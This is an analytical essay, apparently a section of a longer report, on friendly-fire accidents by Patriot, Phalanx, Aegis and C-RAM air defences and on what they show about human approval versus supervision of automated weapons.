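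This objection is stronger for some of the errors than for others. Even skilled operators could not have known that a ghost track was false if nobody had warned them about ghost tracks. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute to decide, and training that taught them to question a lone symbol might have led them to wait. The tactical director needed only to understand the weapon well enough to know what its launchers would do when they became ready. Hawley agrees about procurement, and lists better development, healthy distrust and real expertise as the conditions for using such a weapon safely.

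Any diagnosis that starts from two accidents risks hindsight bias. But Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, eleven years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon. Hawley calls this "an unreasonable performance expectation" because it requires long periods of alertness and a continuous understanding of the situation from someone who has almost nothing to do. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) similarly write that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Hawley doesn't conclude that people should approve every shot, however. Operators who insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed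 by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and a crew that trusts the machine too little is also dangerous.

### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The quickest remedy, putting the launchers on standby, helped to cause the F/A-18 shootdown. After that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, let the batteries fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised it, even in self-defence. This was the strictest form of human approval. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the war, but it made no more launches of any kind, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot was defending. Hawley thinks that a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the controller could give permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

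The Defense Science Board recommended a less drastic change, which was to give operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4 IFF, improve the links between air defence systems, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

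The Army then tried to move the firing decision from the two people in a van at each battery to a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. The centre would have a fuller picture of the airspace and would become, in Hawley's phrase, the "trigger-puller". The Army tested the idea together with new software in 2006. Wrongful shots like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as tracks that the system lost or confused with one another.

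Hawley's team had warned before the trial that the test unit's training was going poorly, so the result partly reflects the crews' poor preparation and doesn't show that the new centre was a bad idea. The test was still fairly realistic, because the Army would have trained ordinary crews in much the same way. These problems were mostly ignored in the formal request to release the software.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had added more oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But it had not made the training much longer, and its personnel system still reassigned people before they became truly proficient. In tests of later software, similar mistakes recurred, especially when events departed from the script.

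### Two Phalanx accidents

Phalanx, the naval gun adapted for C-RAM, has also hit friendly targets. On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was off the coast of Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby, when Iraq launched anti-ship missiles. Missouri fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that draw a missile's radar away from the ship. By the usual account, Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in its automatic target-acquisition mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away, but killed nobody.

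The gun worked roughly as designed, since chaff is meant to look like a target on radar. The human error seems to have been leaving the gun in automatic mode while a friendly ship and its decoys were in front of it. A no-engage sector could have blocked the shot, but because both ships could move, someone would have had to keep adjusting the sector during a missile attack.

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was holding a gunnery exercise in the Pacific while a US Navy A-6 bomber towed a target for it. An officer approved fire at the towed target, but the radar on the ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the plane, and the gun shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. The usual explanation is that the officer gave the order to fire too early, while the plane was still within the gun's range.

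That order doesn't establish which mode the gun was in, because the officer could have meant for the operator to press the fire button or to let the gun engage by itself. Accounts of both Phalanx accidents are much less detailed than the Patriot inquiries, so the errors described here are the most likely interpretations, not firm findings.

| Accident | Mode | Last human act before the shot | If nobody had acted |
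| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | Unclear; probably needed approval | The crew launched the missile | Patriot would probably have held fire |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | The director ordered the launchers to ready | Patriot would have held fire |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Apparently none after the crew set the mode | The gun fired |
| A-6, 1996 | Unclear | An officer gave the order to fire | The gun would have held fire |

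Only the Missouri case fits the usual picture of a supervisor who doesn't stop an automatic weapon in time. In the other three, the shot probably followed an action by a person who was wrong about what the weapon had detected or would do next. More time to veto would not have corrected either kind of mistake unless the person also learned of it.

The F/A-18 shootdown is probably the most useful warning for a C-RAM crew. Keeping a gun in automatic mode but blocking it from firing while helicopters are nearby is much like keeping Patriot on standby. Whoever lifts that block needs to know that the gun may immediately fire at whatever it is already tracking.

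### What inquiries can establish

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, criticises investigations that trace events back until they find an operator to blame. The British board didn't do this. Most of the contributory factors it identified, such as the classification criteria, the missing codes and the aircraft's route, were outside the Patriot crew's control.

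But the board could not show how much each factor mattered without knowing how often the same factor was present when nothing went wrong. Boards of inquiry do not investigate flights that end safely. Other batteries may also have lacked Mode 1 codes, and other aircraft may have flown home with dead transponders that nobody noticed.

The accidents don't yield a single error rate. Hawley's 18% is two wrongful shots out of eleven engagements. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three out of twelve, because it includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Patriot didn't fire in that case, so 18% is the better figure for wrongful shots. The same two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition flights come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times,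 so even a very unlikely failure could be expected eventually.

A pilot's chance of being shot down on a flight was small, but a commander who is about to let a battery fire wants to know how often its targets are real. On the evidence of 2003, nearly one in five was not. That share is based on only two errors, so one more or one fewer would change it to 27% or 9% if the number of engagements stayed the same.

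The number of accidents can be uncertain at first. When three US F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, Central Command attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could have meant a ground-based missile system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was suspected.

To compare human approval with supervision, we would need the number of engagements in each mode, including those that went well and those that a person stopped. The public findings on 2003 don't include the mode used for the nine successful shots at ballistic missiles. If Patriot took all nine shots in automatic mode, automatic fire was right nine times out of ten, counting the F/A-18 as its one error, and human approval was wrong the one time it was probably used.

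## Accidents in which a person approved the shot: Vincennes, Flight 752 and Gettysburg

The published findings on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 leave it unclear whether a person approved the shot at the Tornado, so those cases can't settle whether approval prevents errors. Three other cases are clearer. In 1988 the captain of the US cruiser Vincennes turned a firing key and destroyed an Iranian airliner. In 2020 an Iranian missile operator fired at a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran. All 466 people on the two airliners died. In December 2024 the captain of the US cruiser Gettysburg decided to fire at what turned out to be American jets. By the published accounts, none of these weapons would have fired unless a person acted.

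### Who does what on an Aegis ship

Both cruisers used Aegis. Its SPY-1 radar finds objects in the air, and its computers give each one a track number and display it in the combat information centre, a dark room inside the ship where the crew fights. Titles vary from ship to ship, but four jobs matter here:

- The identification supervisor works out what each track is.
- The anti-air warfare coordinator manages the defence against aircraft and missiles, and recommends targets.
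- The tactical action officer runs the fight for the captain and may have authority to release weapons.
- The commanding officer, usually a captain, has the final say.

The crew checks IFF first, then the track's speed, height and course, and whether it fits an airline route or a friendly flight plan. If there is time, someone warns the aircraft by radio. The captain or a delegate then gives the order, and an operator launches the missile. Aegis can also fire without a fresh order, under rules the crew enters beforehand, but the Navy's investigators treated both Aegis shootdowns as the captain's decision.

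The captain answers to the admiral commanding the strike group, which consists of the carrier and its escorts. The Navy generally works by "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts within standing orders and the superior steps in only to stop a mistake. The admiral's staff thus supervises the captain as a human on the loop supervises a machine, and if the captain decides to fire, the ship fires unless the staff intervenes. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, one person had to approve each shot, and several others could have vetoed it.

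### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Airbus was flying to Dubai along a recognised airway. About seven minutes after take-off Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's equipment had tracked the airliner correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation later examined its recorded data, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew also picked up a military code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The most likely explanation is that an operator had left the IFF equipment pointed at the airport, and it received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

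Someone called the track an F-14, and the crew continued to treat it as one. Crew members then reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although their own displays showed it climbing. The investigation attributed these reports to stress and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit the attack they expected.

The display's design made that mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers. One later theory is that the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to another aircraft, which really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the other aircraft's data.

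Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, many times the 6 seconds that Andrews and colleagues allow for an average approval. The airliner had climbed to about 13,500 feet in seven minutes, an average of nearly 2,000 feet a minute, so two altitude readings taken 15 seconds apart would have differed by almost 500 feet. The crew had time to compare readings several times. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the altitude again, and Rogers, who believed the aircraft was an F-14, had reason not to wait. The aircraft was about ten nautical miles away and covering six nautical miles a minute.

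An officer on Vincennes warned that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. Rogers had also meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off while the crew repeated its radio warnings. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft wasn't a threat, but that did not stop Vincennes from firing. Sides had older equipment than Vincennes, which suggests that the two crews reached different conclusions because they interpreted their information differently.

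### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the United States to strike back but kept its civil airspace open. Shortly after 6 a.m. that morning, a Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, and a crew from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot it down with two missiles from a Tor, a mobile short-range air defence system. All 176 people on board died.

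According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. The radar therefore detected a real aircraft but gave its direction wrongly by more than 100 degrees, so a plane climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching the capital. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

The operator was supposed to get permission from a command centre before firing. According to the Iranian account, the operator's message didn't get through, but they launched anyway. The Guard commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh said the operator had about ten seconds to decide. A second missile followed about half a minute after the first.

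More time would probably have helped here, since civil controllers had cleared the flight to leave and knew what it was. With a working link to the missile crew, they could have identified it in one short exchange. The rule requiring permission to fire was also right for the circumstances, but it failed because the operator could physically launch without that permission, so the operator's own approval was enough. Other airliners had left the same airport safely that morning, but nobody has published whether Tor crews considered firing at any of them.

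This account rests largely on what Iran has chosen to disclose. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but judged Iran's explanation seriously incomplete.

### How Gettysburg came to distrust nothing

There is much more public evidence about Gettysburg. The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The cruiser was the first of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

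The cruiser Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown, and that the two ships operated together on only seven of the 45 days leading up to it. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the crews had no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

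Three systems should have told the cruiser which aircraft were friendly, and all of them were unreliable:

- IFF failed intermittently in several ways. Sometimes it displayed old replies, and sometimes it didn't show replies in the newest encrypted mode at all.
- Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, had been dropping out for days.
- A system that combines the radar measurements of several ships and aircraft didn't always match its tracks with the IFF replies.

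The naval history blog Station HYPO, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, writes that the radar-sharing system was down that night and that a working one would have removed any chance of friendly fire. The second claim is probably too strong. Combining radar measurements gives a better track of an object, but someone still has to decide whose it is, and the investigators found mistakes in how people made that decision.

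Many sailors knew that IFF was unreliable. But a new watch had just taken over when the ship fired, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its operators did not know IFF had failed. The crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, so commanders outside the ship had less reason to ask about them.

That ignorance made the lack of an IFF reply misleading. As an invented example, suppose an unknown track is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, missiles never reply, and friendly jets reply 95% of the time when IFF is working. A missing reply then raises the chance of a missile from 50% to about 95%. If IFF is broken, friendly jets don't reply either, so the chance stays at 50%, but a captain who doesn't know about the fault would still put it at about 95%.

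### The night of 21–22 December 2024

Truman's aircraft were attacking Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave, how they would come back, or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times gives the times of the events in Zulu time (Greenwich time), so it dates the shots to late on 21 December, though it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

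| Time (Zulu) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches the planned strikes. |
| About 6 to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down. |
| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected. Commanders switch more jets to defence against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges of Gettysburg is surprised and calls superiors to voice concern. |
| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The defending jets return to the carrier. Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter. Its crew believes that all friendly aircraft are already back on board. |
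| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg launches an SM-2 missile at a Super Hornet (an F/A-18F) serving as a tanker. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff sees friendly markings on the supposed missile. Someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." |
| 11:26 p.m. | By now Gettysburg has launched another SM-2, at a Super Hornet behind the tanker. |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, gives no order to break off or cease fire. |

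The tanker's pilot watched the missile leave the ship and thought it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards their jet. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked the weapons officer, who replied, "Yeah, I'm watching it." They ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers pulled both from the water.

The crew behind them had taken fuel from that tanker a little earlier. They saw it explode, then saw another missile curve towards their own aircraft. The pilot lit the afterburners and asked for one more second before ejecting. The missile burned out, passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The crew landed on the carrier.

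Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire.

### What the screens showed and what the crew inferred

When a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado and killed its crew, the computer had displayed a missile symbol. On Gettysburg, the returning jets appeared as "unknown", so it was probably the watch that misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles. The redacted findings leave out much of how this happened.

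The guess had some basis. The Houthis were attacking, and a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. A jet landing on a carrier flies low and straight at a ship, as an anti-ship missile can. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft was already on deck, so anything still in the air could not be friendly.

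Other sources of information were also impaired. The cruiser had reduced its SPY-1 radar coverage so that the helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The new watch had little history for tracks that an earlier watch with full coverage might have followed throughout their return.

AP (2025) summarises the investigators' criticism as poor training and excessive reliance on technology. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* likewise says the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's data. This form of automation bias differs from the one most of the experiments tested, because no machine is known to have recommended these targets. The watch seems to have trusted the equipment to mark friendly aircraft, and so treated the absence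 of a mark as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to accept if it includes electronic failures, because the same article describes the IFF fault, and the investigators' conclusion lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances. The investigators still blamed Hodges, finding that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available.

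### Whether more time would have helped

The investigation found that people on watch across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also lists the missing backup, weak cohesion and too little joint training as causes, and does not mention a shortage of time.

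This finding is about the whole strike group, and the captain's own situation may have felt quite different. The public accounts don't include how long Hodges had between hearing of each track and ordering the shot. A subsonic cruise missile covers ten miles in about a minute, so a captain who believes one is coming will not want to spend long on checks.

Even so, a short wait could have helped identify the jets. A Super Hornet slows to roughly 140 knots to land on a carrier, about a quarter of the speed of a typical subsonic cruise missile, and takes more than four minutes to cover ten miles at its landing speed. If the jets had already slowed, the radar track alone was a reason for doubt, and if they hadn't, they soon would have. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether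 speed was one of them.

The strike group's delay was the one that mattered for the aircraft behind the tanker. By 11:25 the lawyer had seen the friendly markings and the radio call had gone out. Telling Gettysburg to hold fire takes a few seconds, and the next launch came about a minute after the earlier one. The investigators found that the admiral should have intervened to stop that shot. The battle watch captain went almost five minutes without giving an order, and Gettysburg ignored or didn't hear others' calls to cease fire.

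The people with the power to veto therefore did no better than the captain who approved. They had a good warning from a person whose screen showed the right answer, but they still let the default action proceed. Nobody needed to understand the whole situation to order a pause, because the lawyer's observation was enough to justify one.

### Where restraint worked

AP reports that the ship stopped the missile aimed at the jet behind the tanker shortly before it would have hit, and The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated. The aircrew's accounts mention only that its motor burned out and that it missed. Both versions could be true, because an SM-2 normally needs the ship's radar to light up its target at the end of its flight, and the aircrew couldn't tell whether someone on the ship had switched that off. Two days after the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking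 into this possibility. If someone did stop the missile, this is the clearest case among these accidents of a late veto working, but the published record doesn't confirm who acted or when.

The reason the third friendly aircraft survived is also unclear. Somebody may have refused to fire, recognised the jet or finally heard the radio, or the aircraft may have flown out of danger before anyone decided. Because the system required approval to fire, the aircraft would have survived even if the crew had only hesitated. The authorisation role is meant to ensure that hesitation prevents a shot.

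The best-documented act of restraint was by the pilot who held off ejecting for one more second. Waiting probably saved the jet, although investigators concluded that ejecting would also have been justified.

Few records exist of crews correctly holding their fire. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation, and a senior officer said more than 30 US surface warships had taken part in the fighting. Crews must have looked at a great many friendly tracks in that time and decided not to fire. On that night, though, at least two of the six objects known to have been fired on and hit or nearly hit were friendly. That is a third, compared with 18% for Patriot in 2003, but it comes from the worst night of a long campaign, chosen because something went wrong.

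### What the Navy changed

After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem turned out to affect ships across the fleet, so other captains had been relying on the same flawed information.

Training and software address different parts of the accident. Reliable IFF would probably have prevented the misidentification that night, but it would not have made the battle watch captain give an order. Equipment will also fail again in other ways. Two cheaper measures might help in the most dangerous case, when a crew doesn't know that its equipment has failed. A console could prominently show when IFF last received a good reply from any aircraft, and a watch could refuse to take over until someone has briefed it on every fault.

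Responsibility is harder to trace. The Navy redacted names and punishments, though a senior officer told reporters that it had taken action "across all the operators involved". Hodges handed over the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and Station HYPO writes that Hodges was not fired. Some outlets reported that the Navy "relieved" Hodges, but the Navy uses that word for every captain who hands over a ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the fleet, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group.

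The aircrew had seen too little of this. Some of their accounts reached social media before the investigation was published, and investigators attributed the leak to anger that nobody was being held to account and nobody was preventing a repeat.

### Why approval did not prevent these errors

These crews decided in time, but they approved shots that they wrongly believed were necessary. The simple model of approval and veto assumed that crews could be slow but never wrong, and if that had been true, requiring approval would have saved both airliners and the tanker. Requiring a person to act protects against hesitation, distraction and late information, but it does little when that person is confident and mistaken.

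Three things made the crews confident in their mistaken judgements. They all expected an attack, because an attack or battle was under way or had just ended. Each crew believed that it was the target or was protecting something vital, which made holding fire seem reckless. Each was also wrong about one fact that made the other evidence seem to fit an attack: whether the aircraft was sending a military transponder code, which way the launcher was pointing, or whether all the friendly jets had landed.

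Carlson, on another ship, and the lawyer, at another screen, could see past that fact, but neither gave the order that would have stopped the weapon. An independent second opinion is therefore worth more than another approval by someone with the same display and briefing, but only if the person who holds it can stop the weapon.

For C-RAM, a second opinion is practical mainly against slow drones, which may leave a minute for judgement, about the time between Gettysburg's two launches. A base could use part of that minute to ask someone outside the gun's control room, such as an air traffic controller, whether the track is friendly. This would help only if crews had agreed beforehand not to fire if that person says it is.

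### Two friendly-fire losses in 2026

Central Command first blamed air defences for the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but a Kuwaiti fighter pilot now seems to have shot them down. *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz resulted from US error* (Cunningham, 2026) links to a headline that attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti jet. The crews ejected safely, but an Iranian missile shot one of the pilots down again about a month later, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran* (2026).

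On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. Iran first claimed to have shot the plane down. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* quotes Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". An uncrewed boat rescued the pilot, who was in good condition.

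Neither case is evidence for or against automatic fire. The public accounts of the Kuwaiti losses don't cover what the pilot's instruments showed, and Central Command has not identified the aircraft that fired on the F-16 or explained how the target was chosen. Its full investigation was still under way on 6 December.

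## What the combat record and surveys of deployed systems show

Accident inquiries leave out successful engagements, of which C-RAM has had several hundred. There seem to be no public reports of its gun hitting a friendly aircraft, and few of people hurt on the ground. This could be because crews supervise the gun well or because nearly everything it could fire at was a real shell, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which.

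### Interceptions in Iraq and Afghanistan

The gun reached Iraq in May 2005 and made its first interception, of a mortar bomb, in March 2006. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008), an Army news article, dates the 100th to late March 2008, which works out at about one a week. C-RAM had also given more than 1,500 local warnings since July 2005.

KBR, a contractor that helps maintain the system, reports more than 300 interceptions and 6,600 warnings for the units it has supported. KBR doesn't date the count but mentions a contract from September 2018, so the count probably covers at least 13 years. If the two counts are comparable, the gun made 100 interceptions in its first two years of success and only about 200 in the next ten, most likely because militias fired less at the bases after 2008.

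Rider's figures come to one interception for every 15 warnings and KBR's to one for every 22. These ratios are not success rates, because many bases had alarms but no gun, and the gun does not fire at rounds that will land harmlessly. Calculating a success rate would require the number of rounds the gun fired at, which neither source provides.

The closest substitute is Klevemann's August 2008 report that the gun shot down 60 to 70% of rounds in tests. The Pentagon test office, in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, called the system "very effective" at reducing casualties in fiscal 2006, but gave no figures and didn't separate the gun's contribution from the alarms'.

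According to Defense Daily, C-RAM stopped one of five rockets at Kabul's airport in August 2021, and three landed outside the airfield. That is a success rate of 20%, or 50% if C-RAM correctly did not engage those three. There is very little other evidence from Afghanistan. The U.S. Army's *Air Defense Command, Control and Intelligence* (2015), a budget document, places C-RAM at multiple sites there, but there seems to be no public count of interceptions.

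### Harm to aircraft and to people below

Software is partly responsible for the lack of accidents with aircraft. C-RAM's programme director, Michael Van Rassen, told Rider that some possible engagements "were automatically aborted" because the gun's bullets might have endangered friendly aircraft, but he gave no number. These automatic aborts are still the only cases of withheld fire in combat that the Army has described in any of its published tallies.

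The air picture also improved. *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq* (Walker, 2010) reports that the programme linked the military's radars in Iraq so that an aircraft detected by several of them appeared on the screen only once. This probably removed one source of false tracks like the one that may have led to the F/A-18 shootdown.

The absence of publicly reported mistakes is better evidence against some kinds of mistake than others. The Army could hardly hide the downing of a crewed helicopter, but a burst that missed one at night might appear only in a classified log, and a small friendly drone that the gun destroyed by mistake might never make the news.

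The danger on the ground comes from falling metal, even though shells that miss explode when their tracer burns out, according to Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges*. Raytheon's claim that this ammunition "eliminates collateral damage" is too strong, because an exploding shell still leaves fragments and some shells may not explode. If one in 100 failed (an invented rate), an average engagement of 300 rounds would drop three live shells.

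Several incidents in Baghdad fit this concern, though none is clear-cut:

- Soon after the US embassy installed C-RAM, a rocket aimed at the Green Zone, the fortified government district, hit a house and injured a child. Iraqi officials told AP that C-RAM may have tried to intercept it.
- On 29 May 2021 remnants from C-RAM fell on a hospital during an embassy drill but hurt nobody, according to a security source in Shafaq News' *Missile remnants of the US C-RAM land in government hospital in Baghdad* (2021).
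- On 13 January 2022 an attack on the embassy injured two civilians. The defences reportedly intercepted two of the rockets, according to Crisis Group (2022), which doesn't attribute the injuries to either side's fire.
- On 30 March 2026 debris from an intercepted drone injured at least two people in west Baghdad. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, lists responsibility as contested because a police official credited Iraqi air defences while a local Facebook account blamed the embassy's.

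The child's case would be hard to resolve even with a perfect investigation, because a rocket that C-RAM damages still comes down somewhere, possibly on a house it would otherwise have missed. This matters more at the embassy, which is in the middle of a city, than at a desert base.

### Baghdad in 2026

C-RAM shot down an armed drone at the embassy on 6 July 2021, a coalition spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2021). When the 2026 attacks began, nobody had fired on the embassy for more than two years, according to The Jerusalem Post. Once they began, C-RAM was in action almost daily through March.

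Some drones got through. Reuters (2026) reported that on 10 March one struck near a guard tower at the embassy's Diplomatic Support Center, beside Baghdad airport, without injuring anyone. The defences reportedly stopped five others in that attack, though it is unclear which weapon did so. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, argues that the attack was still a partial success because people had to take cover and work at the site stopped.

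The reports from 14 March conflict. Shafaq News' *Rocket attack hits US Embassy compound in Baghdad* (2026) reports that a rocket hit the embassy's helicopter pad and cites a security source who said the attack had destroyed C-RAM. About three hours later, the same outlet published *US Embassy attack damages satellite communications system in Baghdad* (2026), in which a source said that C-RAM "did not intercept" a drone that hit the compound. The gun's destruction would fully explain that failure, but C-RAM was firing again three days later. Either the embassy had another gun or quickly got a replacement, or the first source was wrong.

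The attack early on 17 March, with rockets and at least five drones, was the heaviest of the war up to then. Nazeh and Rasheed (2026), in *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say*, quote a witness who saw three drones approach. C-RAM shot down two and the third struck inside the compound. The next morning a drone started a fire at the edge of the grounds, a security official told AFP (*Iraqi security official says drone hits US embassy in Baghdad*, 2026).

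C-RAM then went unused for about 20 days. When Iraqi air defences next detected a drone over the Green Zone, the embassy activated the system but didn't intercept the drone, according to Shafaq News. The source's one-sentence account leaves the reason unclear. The gun may have fired and missed, the drone may have turned away, or someone may have looked at the track and decided not to shoot. The last would be a rare public example of human restraint.

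On 27 October the embassy's defences fired again. Two security sources told Reuters (*Drone intercepted near Baghdad's Green Zone, military statement says*, 2026) that the defences had shot down two drones, while the official Iraqi figure was one.

### What the figures leave out

Four numbers are missing from all of this, and the Army probably has at least some of them in its own logs:

- Attempts: how many rounds and drones the gun fired at, including the misses.
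- False alarms: how many tracks the computer classed as threats that turned out to be something else.
- Vetoes and refusals: how often a person stopped the gun or declined to fire it, and how often that was right.
- Mode: whether the gun needed approval for each engagement or fired by itself.

The mode is also unknown in the best-known naval case. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. The short range does not establish that the gun fired automatically, even though a subsonic missile covers a mile in roughly six seconds. The crew may have followed the missile from much further out and approved the shot, or switched the gun to automatic, well before it came that close. The interception shows that Phalanx can work as a last defence in combat, but it is not evidence for either in-the-loop or on-the-loop control unless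 the mode is known.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence of good supervision

KBR's 300 interceptions would have taken about 460 attempts at a success rate of 65%, the middle of Klevemann's range. If none was a wrongful shot, the true rate of wrongful shots is probably below one in 150, because a rate that high would produce no wrongful shots in 460 attempts only about 5% of the time. Patriot's rate in 2003 was two in eleven. The C-RAM estimate is crude and some mistakes may have gone unreported, but its rate against shells has almost certainly been much lower than Patriot's.

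The reason is harder to establish. At two hypothetical bases, the computer presents 460 tracks as threats. At the quiet base, hardly anything flies except shells, and the crew approves every track it sees. The busy base has many friendly aircraft and an excellent crew. The shares below are invented.

| | Quiet base | Busy base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracks that are not hostile | 0.1% | 5% |
| Wrong tracks that the crew refuses | None | 99% |
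| Expected refusals | 0 | 23 |
| Expected wrongful shots | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Chance of a clean record | 63% | 79% |
| Expected wrongful shots if 20% of tracks are not hostile | 92 | 0.9 |

Both bases are likely to have a clean record, so a commander learns little from one about which crew they have. They could tell from the number of refusals, which is 23 at the busy base and zero at the quiet one.

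C-RAM's early years in Iraq were probably more like the quiet base, because mortar bombs are easy to recognise and the computer aborted some engagements before a person had to. The crews may also have been excellent, but they would rarely have faced shells that tested their skill.

### When the target is a slow drone

The last row of the table is the main reason not to assume that the combat record will hold for drones. A crew that approves every engagement does well when nearly all the tracks are shells but very badly when one track in five is something else, and the commander could not have foreseen this from the crew's earlier record.

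Baghdad's airspace in 2026 had several features of the busy base. The embassy has a helicopter pad, and the airport is in the same city. On 17 March, separate defences at the airport shot down an aircraft heading for the Diplomatic Support Center, according to Shafaq News' *Drone shot down near US Embassy in Baghdad*. Iraq's own air defences were also operating, and at least once they found a drone before the embassy reacted. Information from these other defences could help the embassy's crew check their own assessment, but it could also mislead them, as when two Patriot batteries reinforced each other's error about the F/A-18.

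Drones also make it harder to judge whether a shot was wrongful. The October drones were probably unarmed and on reconnaissance, according to security sources cited in UA.News' *Baghdad reports two drones shot down near US Embassy*. Debris fell in the Shorja market, on al-Rashid Street and in the Kadhimiya district. Nobody reported casualties, and a reconnaissance drone may be preparing the next attack, so the shots may have been justified. But a commander has to weigh the risk of a later attack against the danger of debris to people in the market, and a computer that only classifies tracks as hostile or friendly will not do this.

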